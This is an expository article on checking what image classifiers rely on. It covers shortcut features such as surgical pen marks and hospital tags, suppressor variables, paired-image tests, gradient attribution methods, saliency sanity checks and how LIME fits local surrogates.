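# Counterfactual Images, LIME and Gradient Attribution as Tests of What an Image Classifier Relies On

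## What it means for an image classifier to rely on a feature

An image classifier is a computer program that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "melanoma" and "benign mole". The score usually runs from 0 to 1, and people often read it as a probability. A threshold, commonly 0.5, turns it into a prediction. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. Developers show the network many labelled images and adjust its parameters until the scores match the labels, rather than writing rules for each label. The chest X-ray network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) had nearly seven million parameters, and reading them would not reveal which properties of an X-ray produced a given score.

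A classifier can be right for a bad reason without anyone noticing. Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier that had European approval as a medical device. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without pen marks. The classifier correctly identified 90 of the benign moles (84.1%) as benign without ink, but only 49 (45.8%) with it. The study suggests this happened because pen marks were common in the melanoma photographs used for training. Cropping the marked pictures down to the mole raised the figure to 97.2%, higher than for unmarked skin, so the crop evidently did more than remove the ink.

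The pen mark is a shortcut, a feature that the classifier relies on and that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Delzer and Bender (2026) collect other cases in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, including a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and one that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

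Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because developers usually take the test images from the same collection as the training images, so both contain the same misleading pattern. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained classifiers on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random positive image gets a higher score than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The classifiers reached 0.92 on test photographs with the same 80/20 pattern, but only 0.79 when half the dogs and half the cats had the watermark. The first test set alone would not have revealed the problem. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out that an unbiased test set is not always available. Intervening on the suspect variable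 removes the need for one.

### Informative, relied on, improper

Here, a feature is any property of an image that a person can name, such as a watermark, a colour or the position of a leg. A feature may occupy one region of the image, as a pen mark does, or extend across all of it, as lighting or blur can. Three questions about a feature are easy to confuse.

A feature is informative if it is statistically associated with the label in the data, which can be checked without a classifier. A classifier relies on the feature if its output changes when someone changes the feature and holds everything else fixed. Whether that reliance is improper depends on what the classifier is for.

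A feature can predict the label well without a classifier relying on it. In the X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues, pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from the pixels was correct on 99.95% of the NIH images. But a pneumonia classifier could still have ignored the hospital. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with an imagined cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays. A model might use the timestamp, or it might use only the medical signs that a doctor would use.

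To test reliance more directly, Zech and colleagues built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the classifier scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third source, in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana estimates are rough, since that collection held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is what one would expect if the classifier relied on which hospital an image came from. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody altered an X-ray to look as if it came from the other hospital.

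### Suppressors

A classifier can also rely on a feature that is not informative at all. Suppose it receives two measurements,

x1 = y + d
x2 = d

where y is the quantity to predict and d is a disturbance that has nothing to do with y. Knowing x2 is no help in guessing y. Yet x1 − x2 equals y exactly, so the best predictor subtracts x2. The gain is large. If y and d both have mean 0 and variance 1, the best linear guess from x1 alone is x1/2, with a mean squared error of 1/2; with x2 as well, the error is zero. Training that rewards accuracy will therefore put weight on x2. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Someone who took the two weights, 1 and −1, as a measure of importance would conclude that x1 and x2 contribute equally, a misreading that *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) illustrates with this same example.

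Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. A marker, perhaps in the blood, reveals a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women, who get the disease equally often. A good model subtracts the baseline for the patient's sex. A clinician who learns that sex affects the output may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) write in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting or weather could play the same role in photographs. Clark and colleagues suggest that a watermark across the object could too, since a model has to discount the watermark to identify what is underneath.

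Suppressors show why any claim about reliance has to come with a statement of what was held fixed. Suppose y = 1 and d = 3, so that x1 = 4, x2 = 3 and the output is 1. If we set x2 to 0 and leave x1 alone, the output rises to 4. If we instead change the disturbance d from 3 to 5, as if someone had altered the lighting before taking the photograph, x1 becomes 6, x2 becomes 5, and the output is still 1. Haufe and colleagues think that cases like this put the whole notion of a model "using a feature" in question. By the definition of reliance given above, the predictor relies on x2 and not on d, but we can conclude this only because the definition specifies an edit to the input with the rest of the input held fixed.

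Wilming and colleagues conclude, more strictly, that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. That rule makes sense for a researcher who hopes to learn about the disease from the model, but it is a poor fit for someone checking the model before use, because x2 would count as unimportant even though a fault in it would corrupt every prediction.

### When reliance is improper

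A pure suppressor is not a shortcut, since it does not predict the label, and relying on it often makes a classifier better. Examining the classifier and the data cannot settle whether relying on an informative feature is a fault. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) defines a spurious signal as one that encodes the label without a meaningful connection to the process behind the data, and leaves it to experts in the field to identify such signals. This is easy for a hospital's tag on an X-ray of a child's hand, because the tag has no bearing on the child's age.

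Chest drains are a harder case. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a pneumothorax classifier had an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays that showed a drain and 0.770 on those that did not. The two groups are different patients, who may differ in other ways, so the gap suggests reliance on the drain without proving it. The drain is there because of the disease, so the connection is real and would probably hold in most hospitals. But a doctor in an emergency department wants to find untreated patients, who have no drain. Zech and colleagues warn that models of this kind may generalise well and still be of little clinical use. The drain is a shortcut for that doctor's task, and good results at a new hospital would not rule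 that out.

### Testing with pairs of images

Reliance can be tested directly from its definition by running the classifier f on an image x and a copy x′ that differs only in the feature, then comparing the outputs. The ink study made its pairs with a pen and a camera, but most researchers edit pixels. Results over many pairs can be summarized in several ways.

The score change is the average of f(x′) − f(x). It registers small effects, including those that don't change the predicted class. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the predicted class changes. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, took photographs that contained both a tennis racket and a person and covered the people with grey boxes, leaving the rackets in the picture. The classifier's prediction of whether a racket was present changed in 63% of the photographs,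 though some of those changes may be a response to the boxes.

Adebayo and colleagues use a more specific measure, the spurious score. It applies to an artifact, such as a tag, that went with one particular class in training. Start with images that do not contain the artifact and that the classifier does not already place in that class. Add the artifact to each. The spurious score is the probability that the image now moves into the artifact's class:

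spurious score = P( prediction with artifact = j, given that the prediction without it ≠ j )

where j is the artifact's class. They call a model "spurious" if the score is above 0.85 for one of their artifacts and "normal" if it is below 0.1 for all of them, across all classes, which gives them classifiers of known reliance on which to try out explanation methods. Unlike the flip rate, the spurious score counts movement in one direction only.

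All of these numbers depend on the quality of the image pairs. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image editor, described in *RoentMod*, that adds a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. In every diagnostic model they tested, adding one disease also changed the predicted probabilities of others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the prediction for hernia. They interpret this as a sign of shortcuts, and it likely is one. But radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edited images meant to show some other disease, and in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. If a model predicts a higher probability of an enlarged heart on such an image, it may therefore be correct rather than relying on a shortcut.

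The larger limitation of a paired test is that someone must already have thought of the feature. Zhou and colleagues note that anticipating every artifact is unrealistic for almost any dataset. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The researchers worked out why only afterwards, by going through images by hand. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with the colours inverted.

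The feature must also be editable. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the X-ray, and its appearance often depends on the hospital. Erasing the token is simple, but removing every sign of the hospital is much harder, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

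### A toy classifier

Even with a known feature and a perfect edit, the answer depends on which images go into the test. A very small classifier makes this plain, and it will serve as a common test case for all the methods. Let o be the evidence in the image for the object the classifier is supposed to detect, and t the strength of a tag that has nothing to do with the object, both between 0 and 1. Then

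score = min(1, o + t)

and a score of 0.5 or more means "positive". The object and the tag add up until the score reaches 1, after which more of either makes no difference. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network with this kind of ceiling in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, to show how tests that alter one input at a time can fail.

| Object evidence o | Edit to the tag | Score before | Score after | Prediction flips? |
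|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | remove (t from 1 to 0) | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0.6 | remove (t from 1 to 0) | 1 | 0.6 | no |
| 0.4 | remove (t from 1 to 0) | 1 | 0.4 | yes |
| 0 | add (t from 0 to 1) | 0 | 1 | yes |

The score is always 1 with a full-strength tag and o without one, so adding or removing the tag changes the score by 1 − o and flips the prediction only if o is below 0.5. This classifier's spurious score is 1, the worst possible, because every untagged negative image turns positive once it has a tag. The flip rate is 0 on images where the object is in plain view.

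An auditor could easily get that zero, because the natural way to test for a tag is to collect tagged images and erase it. A tag becomes a shortcut by appearing with the object, so most of the tagged images will have o close to 1.

Real classifiers may not behave like the toy classifier. In the tennis-racket case, Plumb and colleagues compared unedited photographs with and without people. When there was a racket, the classifier found it 86.6% of the time with a person present and 41.2% without. When there was no racket, the presence of a person changed its accuracy by only half a percentage point. The suspect feature therefore matters when the object is present and hardly at all when it is absent, which is the reverse of the toy classifier. An auditor who does not know in advance which pattern a classifier follows has to test images both with and without the object.

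The methods in the following sections try to give some idea of what a classifier relies on when no one yet suspects a particular feature, or to suggest a feature to suspect. Gradient-based attribution uses the derivatives of the classifier's score with respect to the pixels to produce an attribution map, an image-sized array of values for how much each pixel contributed to one prediction. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) switches off patches of the image in many combinations and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, which gives each patch a weight. A counterfactual image is a version of the original changed as little as possible so that the prediction changes, and a person can compare the two to see what made the difference.

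## How gradient-based attribution scores pixels

A neural network turns pixels into a score through a long chain of simple operations, nearly all of them differentiable. Software can therefore calculate, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman displayed these rates as images and called them saliency maps. Many later attribution methods were designed to fix faults in those maps.

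### The plain gradient

Let S(x) be the score for one class on the image x, and let x_i be the value of pixel i. The plain gradient is the list of partial derivatives

g_i = ∂S/∂x_i

taken at the image x. Each one measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to one pixel while all the others stay fixed. If g_i is 2, raising pixel i by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. For small changes δ the network behaves roughly like a linear model,

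S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + Σ g_i δ_i

and the g_i are its weights. The approximation can fail badly for large changes, and erasing a tag is a large change, since it moves many pixels a long way at once.

The calculation uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score back to the input. Developers use the same procedure in training to compute derivatives with respect to the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are with respect to the pixel values. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so Simonyan and colleagues kept the derivative with the largest absolute value.

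One backward pass scores every pixel, however many there are. The user needs access to the network's internals, but doesn't have to divide the image into segments, decide what should replace a deleted region, or train a second network to generate edited images. The maps also help locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 contest in which programs had to draw a box around the main object in a photograph. They derived their boxes from the gradients of a network trained only on image labels, and were wrong on 46.4% of the images with five guesses allowed. The winner, whose system was trained on boxes, was wrong on 29.9%. But locating the object is different from finding what the classifier relies on, which could be a tag rather than the object.

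### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, tracked the derivatives for a single pixel while they altered a photograph so slightly that a person could not tell the first version from the last. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives swung widely. Their remedy is to average the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

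SmoothGrad_i = (1/n) Σ_k g_i(x + ε_k)

where each ε_k is random Gaussian noise. They suggest noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range from the darkest to the brightest value, and about 50 copies, since more made little visible difference.

Smilkov and colleagues picked these settings by eye, and also judged by eye, on 200 images, that SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient. Nobody had a correct map to compare with. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a speckled map might be central to the decision, in which case smoothing would hide pixels the classifier relies on.

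### Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients

A derivative says how sensitive the score is to a pixel. People often want to know how much the pixel contributed, which is a different quantity. In a linear model S = Σ w_i x_i, the natural answer is w_i x_i, the weight times the value. Gradient times input carries this over to networks and scores each pixel

x_i · g_i

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes multiplying each pixel's gradient by its value as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Zero usually means black, so black pixels always score zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which the map can never highlight even if the classifier recognises it.

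Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, makes the comparison image explicit. The user chooses a baseline b, typically an all-black image, which is supposed to contain no evidence for anything. The method fades the real image in from the baseline, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies by the pixel's total change:

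IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the image). In practice, software approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 steps, which takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations instead of one.

The scores have a property called completeness:

Σ IG_i = S(x) − S(b)

The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the score on the image and the score on the baseline, a property called completeness. Users can check the arithmetic this way, because a sum that doesn't match the difference means the calculation needs more steps. A matching sum is weak evidence that any particular pixel received the right share, since dividing the difference equally among all the pixels would also satisfy completeness.

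The four methods so far have more in common with LIME than is obvious from their formulas. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that each of them, like LIME, fits a linear model to the classifier over some neighbourhood of the image.

### Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LRP

Three other popular methods borrow the machinery of backpropagation but do not return the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels.

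Grad-CAM, introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), stops at the last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter k produces a grid of activations A^k that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get one weight per filter,

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij

where Z is the number of cells in the grid. It then adds up the grids with these weights and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse map, because the last layer's grid has far fewer cells than the image has pixels. It shows regions that favour the class and omits regions that count against it.

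Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), carries the gradient all the way back to the pixels but changes how it passes through rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Most of these networks use ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at any ReLU that output 0. Guided backpropagation also discards every negative gradient that arrives at a ReLU. The resulting maps are much cleaner, but their values no longer measure how a small change to a pixel would affect the score. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that inputs which lower the score can disappear from the map.

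Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity to share out. It starts with the whole score at the output and passes it down layer by layer, so that each unit divides its share R_j among the units below in proportion to what they fed into it:

R_i = Σ_j ( a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj ) R_j

where a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j. There isn't a derivative in sight. All the same, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved that in a network of ReLUs this basic rule gives the same answer as gradient times input, provided the sum in the denominator also includes the unit's constant term. LRP comes in several versions with different sharing rules, and the equivalence does not cover all of them.

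Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that return identical outputs for every input, but LRP scored the inputs differently in the two. Under the definition of reliance used here, the two networks rely on the same features, so at least one set of scores is misleading as a measure of reliance.

### The toy classifier

In the toy classifier, score = min(1, o + t), an image with the object in plain view and a full-strength tag has o = 1 and t = 1. The sum is 2, but the score is capped at 1. A small change to either feature doesn't affect the score, so the plain gradient and gradient times input are both 0 for the object and for the tag. SmoothGrad does not help, because with noise of 0.15 on each feature, the sum would have to fall by nearly five standard deviations before the score changed.

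Integrated Gradients does better because it averages each feature's gradient along a path from a black image (o = 0, t = 0). Both features increase together along this path (o = t = α), so the score is min(1, 2α). Each feature's gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, which averages to 0.5. The object and the tag therefore each get 0.5, and the two add up to the full change in the score, from 0 to 1.

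| Image | Plain gradient (object, tag) | Gradient times input (object, tag) | Integrated Gradients, black baseline (object, tag) | Effect of editing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o = 1, t = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | removing it: no change |
| o = 0.4, t = 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.29, 0.71 | removing it: −0.6 |
| o = 0.4, t = 0 | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0 | adding it: +0.6 |
| o = 0, t = 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | adding it: +1 |

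The second row is the most worrying because the tag is the only reason this image counts as positive, yet the plain gradient is 0. This problem, called saturation, arises wherever the score, or some unit inside the network, stops changing when its input changes. Networks usually end with a step that squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, so a partial remedy, which researchers often use, is to differentiate the number that goes into that step. For the toy classifier, that number is o + t, and its gradient is 1 for each feature on every image. This works because the toy classifier applies its ceiling last; a ceiling deeper in a network would still give the tag a gradient of 0.

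Integrated Gradients gives the tag in the first row 0.5 because it brings in both features at the same rate. If the object came in first, it would get 1 and the tag 0, and the reverse order would swap them. The 0.5 doesn't match the effect of fully removing or adding the tag. Removing it from that image changes the score by 0, and adding it to a blank image changes the score by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight-line path by arguing that no other single path always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles.

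That convention is reasonable, but it can miss reliance entirely. Adapting one of their own examples, suppose a different classifier needs both features and its score is min(o, t). On an image with o = 0.3 and t = 0.9, the object's value is smaller along the whole path, so the object gets the full 0.3 and the tag gets 0, even though erasing the tag would lower the score from 0.3 to 0.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports a similar difference on real networks. Integrated Gradients better captured the effect of many pixels together, while deleting one pixel at a time better captured each pixel's effect in isolation. The two methods are sure to agree only when the network behaves like a linear model.

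### Baselines, properties and absent features

Integrated Gradients avoids saturation by comparing the image with a baseline, so its result can depend on the baseline chosen. Suppose we explain the toy image with o = 1 and t = 1, using the same photograph without the tag as the baseline. The classifier's score is 1 along the whole path between the two images, so the tag gets an attribution of 0, whereas the black baseline gave it 0.5. Both attributions are correct for their respective baselines. With real pixels, any pixel equal to the baseline also gets exactly 0, so the method can never highlight a black tag against a black baseline or a white tag against a white one.

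Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content, and note that random noise would qualify, as black does. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of such choices and that anyone who publishes a map should publish the baseline with it. This seems a minimum, because without the baseline, a reader who sees a dark corner in a map can't tell whether the classifier ignored the corner or the corner matched the baseline.

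Attribution maps also score locations, while a feature in the sense used here is a property. The violet ink beside a mole has a colour, a sharp edge and a shape, all in the same pixels. If those pixels score highly, the classifier may be responding to any of these properties. Separate derivatives for red, green and blue would not show which, since a change of shape changes all three colour values. The same ambiguity arises in a map that Sundararajan and colleagues made for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The map gave positive scores to the rims of retinal lesions and negative scores to their interiors, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. That could be right, but a network that responded to the contrast between a lesion and its surroundings might produce much the same map.

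According to Smilkov and colleagues, a white ball on a dark background tends to get positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, though both are evidence for "ball". They found that maps of photographs were clearer when they took the gradients' absolute values, but such a map no longer distinguishes pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it.

A classifier could also rely on the absence of a feature. In the training photographs of Clark and colleagues, the watermark was common on dogs and rare on cats, so a missing watermark was as good a sign of a cat as a present one was of a dog. But a photograph without a watermark has no watermark pixels to highlight. The same problem appears in the third row of the table, where adding the tag would raise the score by 0.6 and turn the prediction positive, but Integrated Gradients gives the tag 0. The plain gradient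 is 1 there, but it identifies the tag only because the toy classifier has an input labelled "tag". In a real image, the gradient would fall on some pixels in an empty corner, and the viewer couldn't tell from the map what was missing.

### The 2018 sanity checks

By 2018 researchers had a dozen or so of these methods and mostly chose between them by judging the maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. The researcher computes a map for a trained network, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a method that reveals this learning should produce a different map.

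"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised a trained network's layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and in a separate experiment randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others as trained. The networks included Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier, and smaller ones for handwritten digits and items of clothing. The paper compared maps using several measures, including the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A second test compared a normally trained network with one trained on shuffled labels, which had to memorise its training images.

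The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. Their maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no classifier. Adebayo and colleagues attributed this to the structure of convolutional networks, in which even a random filter responds differently at an edge than on a uniform surface.

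Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The bird was still visible in their maps of a heavily randomised network. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high if the scores' signs were ignored, but dropped to about zero almost immediately if they were included.

This mixed verdict followed a dispute earlier in the year. A workshop paper by the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note on that paper that, for Integrated Gradients, the similarity came from the analysis. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they score 0 whatever the network does. Those shared zeros alone push the correlation towards 1. When they counted only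 the other pixels, still ignoring signs, the correlation fell to around 0.4, roughly what one gets by multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy. They also conceded that part of what a viewer sees in such a map is the input image itself.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the test's result depends on the task. A digit image contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map should highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map may well do the same. They designed tasks where the correct map would look different. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on this task, because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network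 and both halves for the untrained one. So its failure in 2018 was at least partly due to the images used.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Pure noise scores very well because two noisy maps never resemble each other, and plain gradients are noisy. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so an accurate map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In their own test, they covered regions of the image with blurred patches, in the order given by each map, and measured how the classifier's score changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated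 Gradients, which is close to the reverse of the 2018 ranking. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that patched images are unnatural too, so their ranking is not final either.

The argument about lower layers is weaker when those layers are random too, and guided backpropagation's maps barely changed even then. The 2018 result still supports a useful conclusion, though a narrower one than the original. On ordinary images of a single object, guided backpropagation can produce a convincing picture of the object from a network that has learned nothing, so the picture is not evidence that the network relies on the object.

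Researchers still run this check. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, randomised only the final classifying layer and found that the correlation between the new and original maps fell to 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. When the whole network was randomised, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.26. The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, though by Binder and colleagues' argument, a method that averages away noise should change less. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites their criticisms and keeps the test as one diagnostic among several. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the plain gradient and Grad-CAM were again among the methods most sensitive to randomised weights in convolutional networks, but the paper warns that this "does not imply that they are faithful".

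## How LIME fits a simple model around one image

LIME produces a similar kind of map without using derivatives. It fits a linear model, called a local surrogate, that approximates the classifier only on copies of one image with patches hidden. The linear model's coefficients estimate how much each part of the image adds to the score. LIME needs only the classifier's scores, so it can explain a classifier that runs on another company's server, or a random forest (a large set of decision trees), whose gradient is zero everywhere.

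*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for text and images. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) counted 21,343 papers that had cited the original by January 2025.

### From one photograph to a thousand

LIME first divides the image into superpixels, or segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. By default, it uses an algorithm called quickshift, which treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups points that cluster around the same peak in density. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports an average of about 60 segments per image in its experiments.

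LIME then makes altered copies of the image. In each copy, it switches each segment off independently with probability 1/2. A list z records the result, with 1 for a segment that stays on and 0 for one that is switched off. The original image is represented by a list of all ones.

The classifier takes a complete image as input, so LIME has to fill any segment it turns off. By default, it uses the segment's mean colour. This turns a striped patch into a flat one but hardly changes a patch of clear sky. Users can choose a fixed colour such as black instead. Both the fill and the segmentation can change the result considerably.

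Next, the classifier scores every copy, which takes most of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction by an Inception network took about ten minutes. Garreau and Mardaoui's *What does LIME really see in images?* gives 1,000 copies as the default, but the slides for their later talk of the same title (2022) give 5,000. With either default, LIME makes far more calls to the classifier than Integrated Gradients does.

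### Weights and regression

Some copies resemble the original more than others, and LIME gives those more influence on the fit. It measures the difference between a copy and the original by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. If k of the d segments are still on, the distance works out as

distance = 1 − √(k/d)

and the weight of the copy is

π = exp( −distance² / (2ν²) )

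The number ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. A larger bandwidth makes the weights more equal, and a very large one gives every copy a weight of about 1. A copy's weight depends only on how many segments are off, so hiding a segment of the main object lowers the weight as much as hiding a segment of sky.

| Share of segments still on | Weight at bandwidth 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.98 |
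| 50% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 0% | 0.0003 |

The last step is a weighted ridge regression. Write y_i for the classifier's score on copy i, π_i for that copy's weight, and z_ij for whether segment j is on in it. LIME chooses the intercept β_0 and the coefficients β_j that minimise

Σ_i π_i ( y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij )² + λ‖β‖²

The first term is the weighted squared error of the linear model's predictions. The second is the ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which discourages large values. With 1,000 copies and λ at its default of 1, the penalty is usually small compared with the first term, and Garreau and Mardaoui drop it from their analysis.

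LIME normally highlights the five segments with the largest positive coefficients on the original image. It can also show segments that lower the score in another colour, but doesn't by default. The display leaves out the size of the coefficients, so five segments with coefficients of 0.3 look the same as five with coefficients of 0.003.

The 2016 method differed from this one in several ways. Ribeiro and colleagues filled hidden segments with grey. For each copy, they randomly chose how many segments to keep visible and then which ones, so copies with nearly everything visible were fairly common. Before fitting the coefficients, they narrowed the segments to a fixed number (ten in their photograph examples). They measured closeness by straight-line distance.

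The effect of a bandwidth of 0.25 depends heavily on the choice of distance. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) uses a formula in which the exponent grows with the number of segments that are off. With 10 of 20 segments off, a copy has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰ under this formula and 0.50 under the cosine formula. *GLIME* argues that such tiny weights let the ridge penalty dominate the fit and push the coefficients towards zero. This argument is sound for the formula it analyses but much weaker for the cosine version.

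The cosine version has almost the opposite problem. With 60 segments, about 99% of copies have between 20 and 40 segments off, and their weights all lie between 0.24 and 0.76. Copies with fewer than ten segments off would get weights near 1, but the coin tosses almost never produce such copies. So the surrogate mostly describes how the classifier behaves on images with about half their segments blanked out, which makes it only loosely local. Tan and colleagues also object that LIME's samples lie too far from the original image for weighting to fix the problem.

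### Where the coefficients settle

Two runs of LIME on the same image give somewhat different coefficients because the coin tosses are random. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, without the ridge penalty, the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of copies grows. These limits depend on the classifier, the image, its segments, the fill and the bandwidth.

The proof offers little assurance about any particular run, because the number of copies it requires grows with d⁷ and with e^(4/ν²). At the default bandwidth, the second factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor when there are many segments or the bandwidth is small. But when they ran LIME with 1,000 copies on simple detectors for handwritten digits, the coefficients were close to the predicted limits.

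The general formula for the limit is messy, but for a very wide bandwidth it reduces to

β_j = 2 ( E[f given segment j is on] − E[f] )

where f is the classifier's score and E means the average over all the random copies. In words: take the average score of the copies in which segment j is visible, subtract the average score of all copies, and double the difference. The doubling makes sense once we notice that segment j is on in half the copies, so that E[f] lies midway between the average with the segment on and the average with it off. The formula is therefore the same as

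β_j = E[f given segment j is on] − E[f given segment j is off]

A segment's coefficient is the average change in the classifier's output from showing that segment while the others are shown or hidden at random. This can differ a lot from the effect of hiding the segment in the original image, where all the other segments are visible.

Two special cases help to show what this means. If the classifier is linear, so that its score is a weighted sum of pixel values, a segment's coefficient is the sum over its pixels of

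pixel weight × (pixel value − fill value)

This coefficient equals the amount the score would fall if LIME filled in that segment alone, whatever the bandwidth. A segment already close to its fill colour therefore gets a coefficient near zero, however heavily the classifier weights those pixels.

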